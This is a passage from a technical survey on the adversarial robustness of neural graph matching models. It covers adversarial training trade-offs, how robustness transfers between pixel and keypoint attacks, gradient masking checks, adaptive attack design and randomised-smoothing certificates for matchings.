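A made-up matching example shows how the conflict can arise. Suppose a model must decide which of two ears in the second image is the left one. The shape of the head, which no permitted attack can change, gives the right answer 90% of the time. The fur also provides 100 independent texture cues, each with a mean strength of 0.2 in favour of the correct ear and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has the same mean strength but a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it gives the right answer 97.7% of the time.

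A model trained in the ordinary way will rely mostly on texture. An attacker who can shift every texture cue by 0.4 can lower their average from 0.2 to −0.2, and predictions based on texture are then wrong 97.7% of the time. Adversarial training pushes the model to use head shape instead, which makes the attack useless but lowers accuracy on unattacked images from about 98% to 90%.

PCA-GM shows a similar pattern after pixel training. It loses 10.3 points on ordinary images, and a 20-step pixel attack then lowers its accuracy by only another 0.3 points. Moving a keypoint leaves the image intact, so locality training is less likely to make the network stop using fine texture. That would explain why only pixel training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, though nobody appears to have tested this explanation on a matching model.

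Suggala and colleagues replied in 2019 that the conflict depends on the definition of an attack. They proved that it disappears if the classes are separated by a margin, or if the attacker can only make changes that don't alter the best possible classifier's answer. The texture attack above breaks the second condition because the best classifier for those cues uses the texture, so its answer would change. Their result is correct, but it doesn't help against attackers who ignore that condition.

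### Can a solver be both accurate and robust?

*Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) builds on that reply. It studies networks that learn to solve combinatorial problems, including satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Graph matching is also combinatorial, so this is the closest available theoretical argument to the graph matching case.

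Their attacks change the problem only in ways that keep the correct answer known. For example, the formula "($a$ or $b$ or not $c$) and ($a$ or $c$)" is true when $a$ is true. The attacker may delete $b$ from the first bracket or add "not $b$" to the second, because $a$ still makes both brackets true. For the travelling salesman problem, the attacker adds a new city between two neighbours on the best route. If inserting the city there adds less distance than inserting it between any other two cities, the best new route is the old one with that city inserted.

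Write $R(f)$ for the average loss of a network $f$ on ordinary problems and $R_{\text{adv}}(f)$ for its average loss under the worst permitted change. Making no change is always permitted, so

$$0\le R(f)\le R_{\text{adv}}(f)$$

A perfect solver has zero loss on both unattacked images ($R$) and attacked ones ($R_{\text{adv}}$), because every altered problem still has a correct answer and the solver finds it. If training can reach such a solver, any network that minimises $R_{\text{adv}}$ has $R_{\text{adv}}=0$ and therefore $R=0$, so it is also perfectly accurate on unattacked images.

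The argument proves that a good network exists if the model is expressive enough, a condition Geisler and colleagues state, but not that training will find it. When only imperfect networks are available, robustness and accuracy on clean images can conflict again. Ordinary PCA-GM has an error rate of about 35% on clean images and 86% under a 20-step pixel attack, while the pixel-trained version has an error rate of about 46% on both. Minimising the worst-case error selects the pixel-trained version, although it is worse on clean images.

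The keypoint results are the opposite of what the argument implies. A pixel change of 8/255 doesn't alter the true matching, so an ideal matcher would be both accurate and robust, but pixel training lowers PCA-GM's accuracy by ten points. Locality training raises accuracy, even though the locality attack can make the label wrong. Whether the labels stay correct therefore can't be the main factor in how much accuracy is lost. The limits of the network and of its training data probably matter more.

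Geisler and colleagues also ran an experiment that was better designed to measure small gains. They trained NeuroSAT, a graph neural network for SAT, for 60 epochs (passes through the data) on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, then for ten more epochs with attacks on 5% of the training formulas. As a control, they trained another version on 10% more ordinary data. They ran their experiments with at least five random seeds.

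| Test formulas | Ordinary training | More data | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables | 89.1 ± 0.10% | 89.1 ± 0.07% | 89.6 ± 0.06% |
| 50–100 variables | 81.1 ± 0.64% | 81.2 ± 0.89% | 82.7 ± 0.50% |
| 100–300 variables | 64.4 ± 1.53% | 65.3 ± 1.63% | 67.0 ± 0.74% |
| SATLIB benchmark | 66.1 ± 3.07% | 66.2 ± 4.71% | 63.7 ± 1.88% |
| UNI3SAT benchmark | 86.0 ± 0.75% | 85.1 ± 0.80% | 86.9 ± 0.39% |
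| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0 ± 1.16% | 49.6 ± 1.52% | 54.0 ± 0.48% |

On formulas like those in training, the gain is only half a point, but it is several times the spread, and more ordinary data doesn't produce it. The gains on larger formulas are bigger and less certain. Accuracy falls on SATLIB, though by less than the spread. Randomly altered formulas also cause much less trouble than attacked ones, with ordinary NeuroSAT still getting 86.4% of them right in the 10–40 range. This supports the view of adversarial training as augmentation with examples that are hard for the particular model. (The comparison isn't perfectly even, because fine-tuning adds 17% more epochs and the control adds 10% more data.)

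Adversarial fine-tuning makes NeuroSAT only slightly more robust. The fine-tuned network gets 54% accuracy under attack, while guessing would get 50% because half of the test formulas are satisfiable. Geisler and colleagues had to keep the training attacks mild because stronger ones harmed the network. For satisfiable formulas, they changed at most 1% of the literals (the individual terms in the brackets) during training, compared with 5% in testing. Training a matching model on similarly mild pixel attacks might reduce its clean accuracy by less than ten points, but it would probably protect the model less too.

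### How the gain compares with later models

Researchers have since raised clean accuracy further without adversarial training. The first four rows of the table use figures from Lin and colleagues, and the last row uses figures from ThinkLab.

| Model | Pascal VOC | SPair-71k | Willow |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGMv2 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 97.5% |
| ASAR-GM | 81.1% | 83.1% | 94.2% |
| COMMON with a plain contrastive loss | 81.3% | 83.4% | not listed |
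| COMMON, complete (2023) | 82.7% | 84.5% | 99.1% |
| ThinkLab's 2026 entry | 83.1% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

The third row is the most useful comparison. COMMON uses an encoder close to NGMv2's. Trained with only a contrastive loss, which raises the similarity of true matches and lowers that of all others, it does slightly better than ASAR-GM on both large datasets. Someone who wants only clean accuracy can therefore get the same improvement by changing the loss, without generating attacks.

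The full version of COMMON treats some training labels as mistakes. A slowly updated copy of the network estimates how reliable each labelled match is, and training gives less reliable matches less weight. On Pascal VOC this accounts for about 0.9 points, slightly more than the whole gain from configuration 1. Moving keypoints during training might help for a related reason, by making the model less sensitive to exactly where an annotator clicked.

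Transformer models score higher still. OpenCodePapers lists *GMTR* at 83.6% on Pascal VOC and a variant called GMT-BBGM at 84.1%, four points above NGMv2. These models differ from NGMv2 in much more than their training examples, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of adversarial training. Locality training could also be added to them, but a one-point gain on NGMv2 may not carry over to a model that makes fewer mistakes.

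Some of the newest work has moved to a harder task, in which keypoints may have no partner. *Learning Structured Universe Graph with Outlier OOD Detection for Partial Matching* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) matches each image to a learned graph that contains every type of keypoint, and discards points that resemble none of these types, treating them as annotation errors. *Learning Partial Graph Matching via Optimal Partial Transport* (Ratnayaka, Nichols and Wang, 2024) lets the model leave a keypoint unmatched when no available match is good enough, and still finds the best solution with the Hungarian algorithm. Scores on this task aren't comparable with the scores above, which are for images where every keypoint has a partner.

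The same caution applies to *MARCO* (2026), which scores 87.2% on SPair-71k. It must locate the corresponding point in the second image instead of choosing from a short list of marked points, and an answer counts as correct if it is close enough. *MARCO* uses DINOv2, a much newer image encoder than the VGG16 network in NGMv2. Adversarial training has to alter the encoder's features to make them robust, so the drop in clean accuracy that Ren and colleagues measured on VGG16 may be quite different for a current model.

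## Does the robustness hold against attacks not used in training?

Robustness to a new attack depends on how it differs from the training attack. Ren and colleagues found that their defended NGMv2 models also withstand long pixel attacks and a pixel attack with a different loss. Training on altered pixels helps much less when the attacker moves the keypoints, although training on moved keypoints helps a lot against altered pixels.

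An attack can be new to a model in four ways, and the 2022 supplement tests three of them on defended models:

| What is new | Tests on defended models |
|---|---|
| The input under attack | PCA-GM and NGMv2 |
| The number of steps | 20 steps on PCA-GM, 20 and 50 on NGMv2 |
| The attack's loss | a targeted attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner (C&W), on NGMv2 |
| The budget | none |

### Training on one input, attacking the other

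The PCA-GM experiment crosses the training methods with the attacks. Every attack here takes 20 steps.

| PCA-GM trained with | Pixel attack | Locality attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.04% | 31.47% | 12.56% |
| Pixel adversarial training | 54.15% | 36.73% | 36.48% |
| Locality adversarial training | 46.18% | 51.1% | 38.13% |
| AAR | 56.77% | 46.10% | 44.20% |

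Pixel training adds about 5 points against the locality attack, while locality training adds about 32 against the pixel attack. Part of the difference is that the pixel attack does more damage. It lowers undefended PCA-GM by 51 points, compared with 33 for the locality attack. The difference is still large as a share of the damage, since locality training recovers 63% of the pixel damage and pixel training recovers only 16% of the locality damage.

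These figures slightly understate the robustness gained from pixel training, which also lowers clean accuracy. When the keypoints move, the pixel-trained model drops 17.7 points from its clean accuracy of 54.45%, about half the undefended model's drop. Its lower clean accuracy offsets most of that benefit.

The transfer works mainly in one direction. A plausible but untested explanation is that locality training exposes the later layers to both disturbed features and disturbed edges, while pixel training disturbs only the features. One could test this by training one model on the "location" variant and another on the "structure" variant, then attacking the pixels of both. If the explanation is right, the "location" model should be more robust.

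The 20-step attack may instead be weak against the locality-trained model. Ren and colleagues ran the C&W attack on undefended PCA-GM, where it left 3.72% accuracy, but not on the defended versions. The 46.18% is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy under the worst pixel attack, and the true figure could be much lower. Locality training also gained this robustness while slightly raising clean accuracy, which is unusual enough to justify testing the model with a second attack.

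The combined attack is the most damaging in every row, as expected, since it can do everything the other two can. The locality-trained model leads the pixel-trained one by only 1.65 points against this attack. That is too little to mean much, because the supplement's two figures for undefended PCA-GM differ by more than four points. Locality training still looks like the better of the two methods, because it does about as well in the worst case and is almost 12 points more accurate on unattacked images. Pixel training is preferable only if attackers can't alter the keypoints.

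### More steps and another loss

Ren and colleagues attacked NGMv2 more thoroughly. The row for MI-FGSM is a black-box attack, and the others are white-box.

| Attack on NGMv2 | Undefended | Pixel-trained | ASAR-GM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack, PGD-20 | 24.37% | 70.5% | 70.58% |
| Pixel attack, PGD-50 | 23.94% | 70.5% | 70.58% |
| C&W, 20 steps | 2.31% | 70.72% | 70.79% |
| Combined attack, PGD-50 | 21.46% | 54.09% | 69.6% |
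| MI-FGSM | not listed | 71.33% | 73.23% |

Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 50 makes no difference to either defended model. ASAR-GM trains on attacks of one or two steps, so this is good evidence that its robustness isn't limited to short attacks. The agreement is surprisingly exact, because a difference of one keypoint in 10,000 would have shown up in the second decimal place, and PGD normally keeps moving some pixels back and forth even after it stops making progress. The attack has either reached its limit or stalled.

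The C&W row matters more because it helps check whether PGD overstates the defended models' robustness. The undefended model's accuracy is about ten times as high after 20 steps of PGD as after 20 steps of C&W. With a surrogate loss that poor, PGD could greatly overstate a defended model's robustness too. It apparently doesn't here, since the two attacks agree to within about 0.2 points on both defended models, and C&W is very slightly the weaker one.

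That agreement is reassuring, but how much depends on details the supplement leaves out. If the C&W attack works on the raw scores, it avoids the flat regions of the permutation loss, and its failure is independent evidence of robustness. If it works on the soft matching after Sinkhorn normalisation, the same flat regions could stall both attacks. The strength of the evidence also depends on how the attack's target is chosen.

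The two defended models differ mainly when the attacker can also move the keypoints. The pixel-trained model then loses another 16.4 points, similar to the 17.7 lost by pixel-trained PCA-GM, while ASAR-GM loses 1. Ren and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method is more robust than adversarial training, but for NGMv2 nearly all of that advantage comes from this attack. Under PGD on the pixels, ASAR-GM leads by 0.08 points.

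However, the combined attack is not really unseen for ASAR-GM, because its training examples include moved keypoints. The 15.5-point lead shows that a model should train on both inputs if an attacker can reach both, but not that the regulariser generalises to new attacks. Showing that would require a comparison with NGMv2 trained on the combined attack without the regulariser, which is missing.

### How much one attack can miss

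This problem has already arisen in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. Like graph matching models, these networks produce many linked outputs at once. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) re-tested several published defences with ten attacks, all limited to 8/255, and kept the most successful attack for each image. They scored the models by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

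Testing against a single attack could greatly overstate the robustness of DDC-AT, a defended model. It scored 49.63 on unattacked street scenes and 45.29 under one attack, but only 1.09 under another and 0.02 under all ten together. Models trained on batches that were half unattacked images all ended up near zero.

Halmosi and colleagues first became suspicious of these defended models because they were about as accurate on clean images as ordinary ones. The same is true of ASAR-GM, whose configuration 1 is slightly more accurate on clean images than undefended NGMv2. This is a reason to test ASAR-GM with more than two white-box losses, but it isn't evidence that its robustness is false, and ASAR-GM has passed a C&W test that undefended NGMv2 fails badly.

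In the same experiment, two models trained entirely on attacked images kept some robustness, and both scored 1.3 points lower under the ten attacks together than under the strongest single attack. If ASAR-GM is robust, one might expect a larger set of attacks to lower its score by a similarly small amount. The strongest single attack differed between the two models, so nobody could have picked it in advance. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmentation models, likewise uses the worst result from several attacks as its reliability score.

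Longer attacks can matter in segmentation too. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, trained a DeepLabv3 network on three-step attacks. Its mIoU on Pascal VOC was 32.96 under PGD-10 and 21.05 under PGD-20, a much steeper fall than any in the NGMv2 results. The comparison may be misleading, though, because the longer attack may also have allowed larger perturbations. They list a parameter $\alpha$ of 0.001, and if this is the step size, ten steps cover only about a third of the 8/255 budget and 20 steps about two thirds. Ren and colleagues' steps are large enough to avoid this problem.

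### Gradient masking

A white-box attack fails either because no permitted perturbation does much damage, or because damaging perturbations exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. The second case is called gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. A model with masked gradients scores well against FGSM and PGD but is still easy to break with other attacks.

In a graph matching model, flat regions of the permutation loss could cause gradient masking. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient alone doesn't stop the attack. The attack stalls when the gradient rounds to exactly zero or when rounding errors determine its sign. An evaluator can check for this by counting the pixels whose gradient is exactly zero.

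Ren and colleagues followed a published series of sanity checks and concluded that their model does not suffer from obfuscated gradients. Besides the longer attacks and the C&W attack, they used MI-FGSM, which Zhao and colleagues describe as an iterative FGSM with momentum from earlier gradients. In this black-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and then applies it to the target, so masked gradients in the target can't interfere. If the black-box attack did more damage than the white-box ones, that would be strong evidence of masking.

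MI-FGSM did less damage than PGD to both adversarially trained models. ASAR-GM keeps 73.23% accuracy under MI-FGSM and 70.58% under PGD, while the pixel-trained model keeps 71.33% and 70.5%, respectively. MI-FGSM is clearly an effective attack, since it lowers the accuracy of undefended PCA-GM from 64.78% to 35.89%. These results rule out the crudest kind of gradient masking, in which the white-box gradient is useless and almost any perturbation from another source would do more damage.

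Still, this was probably a fairly easy test, because the surrogate was undefended NGMv2 and its perturbations likely exploit features that adversarial training has made the defended model ignore. A harder test would attack ASAR-GM with perturbations made on the pixel-trained NGMv2, and vice versa. Query-only attacks are another option. Zhao and colleagues mention Square Attack, which needs neither gradients nor a surrogate.

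It remains odd that access to gradients helps the attacker so little against the pixel-trained models. It gained the attacker 18 points against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 classifier, but it gains only 0.8 points against pixel-trained NGMv2, and the 0.3-point drop of pixel-trained PCA-GM is similarly small. Few defended image classifiers show differences nearly that small.

This might have an innocent explanation in a matching model. A pixel attack doesn't change the graph, and because images are cropped around the object, a keypoint's position is informative. A dog's ears, for example, are usually near the top. Pixel training could push the model to rely on layout and coarse shape, which a perturbation of 8/255 can't change. That would explain the tiny drop under pixel attacks, the ten points of lost clean accuracy and the remaining weakness against moved keypoints. One test would be to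 replace the photographs with plain grey images, keep the keypoints, and measure how many matches the pixel-trained model still gets right. A result near 54% would mean that the model barely needs the pixels.

### The keypoints have had weaker tests

The C&W and MI-FGSM attacks apparently change only pixels. The evidence that NGMv2 is robust to keypoint perturbations comes from the one-step attacks and the 50-step combined attack. All of these follow a gradient that doesn't account for changes in the triangulation.

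Results for one-step and 50-step attacks on the same ASAR-GM configuration would also help. If the one-step attack did more damage, that would be a standard warning sign that the 50-step attack was getting stuck.

Keypoints are easy to attack without gradients because there are so few. With ten keypoints in each image, an attacker could try each keypoint at the four corners and four edge midpoints of its permitted square, keep the most damaging position, and move to the next keypoint. One sweep takes 160 runs of the model, and none has to repeat the VGG16 computation because the pixels stay the same. Each run rebuilds the graph, so the search accounts for flipped edges, which the gradient does not. Random positions would also be a useful check. If the worst of a few hundred random placements does more damage than PGD, PGD is not finding the most damaging ones.

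### An attack designed for this defence

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Against ASAR-GM, it would have to deal with the assignment step and the regulariser as well as the triangulation.

To change the assignment, the attack should close the matching margin, not just raise the permutation loss. It would need to recompute the runner-up matching at every step, because the runner-up may change as the pixels change. Running the attack from several random perturbations and towards several wrong matchings would make it less likely to fail because of one bad start or target.

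The attack should also stop targeting keypoints that are already wrong. Segmentation attacks do this either by removing wrongly labelled pixels from the loss or, in Song and colleagues' EroSeg, by starting with correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and raising that threshold at every step. The threshold reaches 0.91 after the first step and 0.98 after the third, so the damage spreads from low-confidence pixels to higher-confidence ones. In graph matching, the weight on each true match could serve as the confidence.

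Neither idea is certain to help. In Halmosi and colleagues' tests, the attack that ignored wrong pixels lowered the score more than a plain cross-entropy attack on one of the two fully adversarially trained models (18.13 against 20.66) but less on the other (26.23 against 23.11). The attacks also used different optimisers, so the loss may not fully explain these differences. It would be best to run both attacks and keep the model's worse result for each image pair.

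An attacker could exploit the regulariser in two further ways. The regulariser only pushes apart the scores of keypoints that look alike, so the attacker could try to swap keypoints that look different. These pairs start with a wider margin, but training may have protected them less. The attacker could also add the regulariser to the attack's loss and maximise $L_{perm}+\beta R$, which would favour perturbations that make similar keypoints hard to tell apart. If neither attack does better than ordinary PGD, the case for the regulariser becomes much stronger.

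An attacker might also edit the graph directly. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied two such attacks on graphs without images, and a defence against them. The keypoint supplement does not include such attacks. This is a minor omission for a system that always triangulates its own keypoints, because an attacker who can only move points can't produce an arbitrary graph.

### Larger budgets

Every attack in the supplement stays within the budgets used in training. Accuracy at 12/255 or 16/255 would show whether robustness declines gradually or drops abruptly just past the training limit.

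Very large budgets can also show whether an attack is failing. At 128/255, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so the attack should leave the model no more accurate than it is on grey images. An image classifier would be reduced to guessing, but a matching model still has the layout of the keypoints. If accuracy stays higher than on grey images, the attack is failing and the results at 8/255 are suspect too. With steps of 2/255, the attack needs at least 64 steps to use the full budget.

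The keypoint budget is harder to enlarge because, at 16 pixels, many more pairs of neighbouring keypoints could swap positions, which would make the original labels wrong.

Researchers increasingly test classifiers at several perturbation budgets. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports results for a range of PGD strengths and under an $\ell_2$ limit, which caps the overall size of the perturbation rather than the change to any single pixel value. Training one model to do well across budgets is harder. According to *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), new training objectives improve only marginally on plain adversarial training, while larger models and ensembles require too much computation.

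### Unforeseen attacks on image classifiers

Classifiers show the same division between new versions of a familiar attack and new kinds of attack. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compares adversarial training with methods that clean up an image before classifying it. Adversarial training generalises better to different attacks within the same limit, and the clean-up methods do better when the type of limit changes.

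Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a CIFAR10 classifier on pixel attacks with a budget of 8/255 and tested it on twelve kinds of attack. Its accuracy was 50.98% under the attack used in training and between 20% and 76% under ten of the others. Under StAdv, which shifts parts of the image slightly instead of recolouring them, accuracy was 6.34%. When the attacker could choose the most damaging of the twelve attacks for each image, accuracy was 1.31%.

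StAdv is the closest of these to the locality attack, since both change positions and leave colours unchanged. The pixel-trained matchers do much better against moved keypoints than this classifier does against StAdv, but the locality attack also weakens an undefended model far less than StAdv does.

How well protection transfers varies a lot, even for the same pair of attacks. In another CIFAR10 experiment, a pixel-trained classifier had 14.87% accuracy under StAdv. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, a pixel-trained network had 61.32% accuracy under StAdv, more than under the pixel attack. The 5 points and 32 points from PCA-GM come from one model on one dataset, so they could easily differ for other models or datasets.

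One-way transfer also occurs in image classification. The CIFAR10 classifier trained with the 8/255 limit kept 59.36% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack, while one trained on the $\ell_2$ attack kept only 29.38% under the 8/255 attack. The 8/255 limit allows an overall change about 3.5 times as large as the $\ell_2$ limit used here. Training on the broader attack covers much of the narrower one, which is also the proposed explanation for why locality training helps against altered pixels.

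Dai and colleagues also prove a result about why a regulariser can help against unknown attacks. Write $d_1(x_i)$ and $d_2(x_i)$ for the furthest that each of two attacks can move the network's output scores on image $x_i$. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the average losses under the two attacks, with $L_1$ the larger, then with high probability

$$L_1-L_2\le\frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\right)+D$$

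where $n$ is the number of images, $M$ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and $D$ is an error term that shrinks as $n$ grows. Penalising score movement under a known attack reduces one of the two distances. It doesn't necessarily reduce the other, so the theorem motivates the method without guaranteeing that it works.

In practice, this penalty raised accuracy under StAdv from 6.34% to 19.50% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Penalising movement under random noise raised StAdv accuracy to 42.25%, but lowered accuracy by ten points under the original pixel attack and by more than seven on clean images. Even then, accuracy under the worst of the twelve attacks was only 8.36%. The AAR acts on lookalikes instead of penalising movement in all the scores. A penalty on movement in the score table would be easy to add to a graph matching model, and might help more than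 the AAR against unanticipated attacks.

Fine-tuning a model on a new attack can weaken its robustness to earlier ones. Dai and colleagues took a classifier trained on $\ell_2$ attacks and fine-tuned it on StAdv alone. Its accuracy under StAdv rose from 2.08% to 54.5%, but its accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack fell from 69.7% to 45.45%. With the penalty in both stages, accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack fell by 7.6 points instead of 24.3. Training to protect an existing pixel-trained matcher against moved keypoints should therefore still include altered pixels, as the combined attack does.

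The tests on graph matching are narrower than those in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which evaluates classifiers on twelve attacks under three types of limit and on common corruptions. Ren and colleagues limit the largest change to any single pixel value or coordinate in all their attacks, so the supplement contains no evidence about blur, bad lighting or an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot.

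## Can a matching be proved stable under every small perturbation?

Yes, but only for a modified version of the model, and only for perturbations much smaller than a change of 8/255 to every pixel value. The usual technique is randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common output. If that output is common enough, a theorem guarantees that it stays the most common after any perturbation up to a certain size. Shao and colleagues adapted the technique to visual graph matching in a method called CR-OSRS (KDD 2024).

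Attacks can only give an upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy. ASAR-GM scores 69.6% under the 50-step combined attack, but other attacks could lower that figure. A proof of stability, or certificate, gives a lower bound. If it covers correct matches for 60% of the keypoints at some budget, worst-case accuracy at that budget is at least 60%, whatever attacks people invent later. The bound counts only correct matches because a certificate proves only that the output is stable, and a wrong matching can be stable too.

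### Smoothing a single label

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat" in a share $p$ of its noisy copies, where each copy has independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel value. Now perturb the photograph by a total length of $\epsilon$, meaning the square root of the summed squared changes. By a 2019 theorem of Cohen and colleagues, which Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, use as their starting point, the share of "cat" among noisy copies of the perturbed photograph is at least

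$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The worst case is a flat boundary, with all the "cat" copies on one side and the perturbation pushing straight across it. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which gives the certified radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $p=0.95$ the radius is $1.64\sigma$, and with $p=0.6$ it is only $0.25\sigma$. Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the formula uses a lower confidence bound on $p$ from a finite number of noisy runs, and this bound must exceed one half. The guarantee therefore holds only with high probability, such as 99%.

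The theorem treats the model as a black box. It requires no gradient or smoothness, so it holds despite the jumps in the Hungarian algorithm's output and the sudden changes in the triangulation. But the guarantee covers only the vote, not the output of the original model run once on the same input.

### Voting on whole matchings

The obvious extension treats each permutation as a label. Suppose that under noise the model matches each of ten keypoints correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. All ten are then correct with probability $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$, and the radius falls from $1.64\sigma$ for one keypoint to $0.25\sigma$ for the whole matching. With 14 keypoints the probability drops below one half, so there is no certificate.

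Assuming that keypoint errors are independent is too pessimistic here, because it gives a 32% chance of exactly one error, which the one-to-one rule forbids. At 95% accuracy per keypoint, ten keypoints average half an error per run. Errors come at least two at a time, so at most a quarter of the runs can contain any. The whole matching is therefore right in at least 75% of runs, which gives a radius of $0.67\sigma$ or more. With 20 or more keypoints, however, 95% accuracy per keypoint no longer guarantees that any single matching appears in more than half the runs.

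A sharper formula recovers part of the loss. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the radius as

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where $p_1$ is a lower bound for the most common output and $p_2$ an upper bound for the runner-up. If the right matching has probability 0.60 and no wrong one exceeds 0.05, the radius is $0.95\sigma$, almost four times the simple formula's $0.25\sigma$. Bounding the runner-up means bounding all 3.6 million permutations at once, which sounds hopeless but isn't. A permutation that never appears in 10,000 noisy runs has a probability below about 0.2%, even after a correction for the number of permutations at 99% confidence. The formula helps most when the errors are scattered. A model that keeps making the same ear swap has a strong runner-up.

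### Voting on each keypoint

Voting on each keypoint separately is usually better. In the example, each keypoint then has a radius of $1.64\sigma$, so any perturbation smaller than that leaves all ten partners unchanged, even though only 60% of the noisy runs produce the whole matching.

Certified keypoints still follow the one-to-one rule when each keypoint's partner is chosen by a separate vote. Each noisy run gives a partner to only one keypoint, so two keypoints can't both receive the same partner in more than half of the runs.

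Segmentation researchers already certify each output separately. Kumar and Goldstein object that statistical uncertainty accumulates over the pixels of a large image, which often leaves some pixels ambiguous. With ten keypoints, the effect is tiny. If each keypoint has 95% of 10,000 votes, spreading a 1% chance of error over all ten certificates lowers the certified radius from about $1.60\sigma$ to $1.58\sigma$.

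Lookalike keypoints are a more serious problem. If the model matches a left ear to the correct ear in 55% of runs and to the other ear in 45%, the ear's radius is $0.13\sigma$, however stable the matches for the nose and paws are. The complete matching is only as stable as its weakest keypoint, but voting on each keypoint separately shows which one that is. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) makes a similar case for maps of which pixels influenced a classifier. It certifies individual pixels because a single bound for the image is hard to interpret.

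### How many outputs can one perturbation change?

Certifying each keypoint separately overestimates what an attacker can do, because the attacker has to choose a single perturbed input, and the perturbation that breaks the ear's match may differ from the one that breaks the tail's. A collective certificate accounts for this by bounding how many outputs one perturbation can change. For a matching, it would guarantee something like "at least eight of these ten keypoints keep their partners".

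Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) show in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* that the collective count is no better than the separate one when every pixel gets equal noise. Each output is then safe inside a ball around the input. Any perturbation long enough to leave one ball also leaves every smaller ball, so the attacker never has to choose which outputs to attack. Their method forces that choice by using different noise for each output, weak in the regions that matter to that output and strong elsewhere.

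Take a keypoint on the left of an image and one on the right. Let $b_L$ and $b_R$ be the summed squared changes to the two halves, and suppose the certificates hold while

$$b_L+0.1\,b_R<1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\,b_L+b_R<1$$

for the left and right keypoint respectively. Breaking either certificate takes a total of 1. Breaking both takes at least 1.82, because adding the two conditions gives $1.1(b_L+b_R)\ge2$. Between those totals, separate counting certifies neither keypoint, while the collective certificate guarantees that at least one survives. With many outputs, a mixed-integer linear program finds the attacker's best split of the budget, and a linear relaxation gives a faster but weaker bound.

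*Collective Certified Robustness Against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai et al., 2024) studies attackers who add nodes to a graph to change the labels of existing nodes. On the Citeseer citation network, with 5% extra nodes, its collective certificate raised the certified share of nodes from 0.0% to 81.2%, and solving the linear program took less than a minute.

A keypoint matcher would probably gain less. The method works best when each output depends mainly on its own part of the input, but a keypoint's features draw on a wide area of the image, and the graph layers then mix features across keypoints. Using different noise for each keypoint also removes the protection against two keypoints being matched to the same partner, because the votes no longer come from the same runs. Any step that repaired such clashes would need its own proof.

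### Center smoothing

Kumar and Goldstein bound how far the output can move, rather than requiring it to stay fixed. Their method, center smoothing, needs a distance between outputs. For matchings, a natural choice is the number of keypoints with different partners. The method looks for the smallest ball under this distance that contains at least half of the outputs for noisy copies of the input, and returns its centre.

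Suppose that for every perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$, more than half of the perturbed input's noisy outputs lie within distance $R$ of the original centre. Then the smallest ball containing half of those outputs has a radius of at most $R$. Since the ball of radius $R$ around the original centre contains more than half of the same outputs, the two balls share at least one. That output is at most $R$ from each centre, so the centres are at most $2R$ apart.

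Finding the exact centre can be very slow, so Kumar and Goldstein choose the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which weakens the guarantee to $3R$. This choice also helps with matching, because the answer is always a permutation that the model produced.

In the ten-keypoint example, 98.8% of the noisy matchings have at most two errors. With the settings from Kumar and Goldstein's experiments, that allows $R=2$ for perturbations up to about $2.1\sigma$, which gives only a weak guarantee that at most six of the ten keypoints change partners. Separate votes protect all ten keypoints up to $1.64\sigma$, so in this example center smoothing is useful only for larger perturbations, or when some keypoints may change partners as long as their number is bounded.

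Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on face detection, image generation and image reconstruction, not on matchings. For a face detector, the method guaranteed a minimum overlap between the boxes found before and after an attack.

### CR-OSRS

Shao and colleagues keep the majority vote, but their method, CR-OSRS, groups similar matchings into one set and certifies the set. In the example, a set of all matchings within two errors of the correct one has a probability of 98.8% instead of 60%, and its radius is $2.27\sigma$. The vote guarantees that, for every perturbation in the certified region, more than half of the noisy runs give a matching from the set. It doesn't guarantee which one, so the matching could swap two ears without violating the certificate.

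| Method, for ten keypoints at 95% | What can't change | Largest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on whole matchings, simple formula | the matching | $0.25\sigma$ |
| Separate vote for each keypoint | every keypoint's partner | $1.64\sigma$ |
| Center smoothing | more than six partners | about $2.1\sigma$ |
| Vote on a set of matchings within two errors | the set's majority | $2.27\sigma$ |

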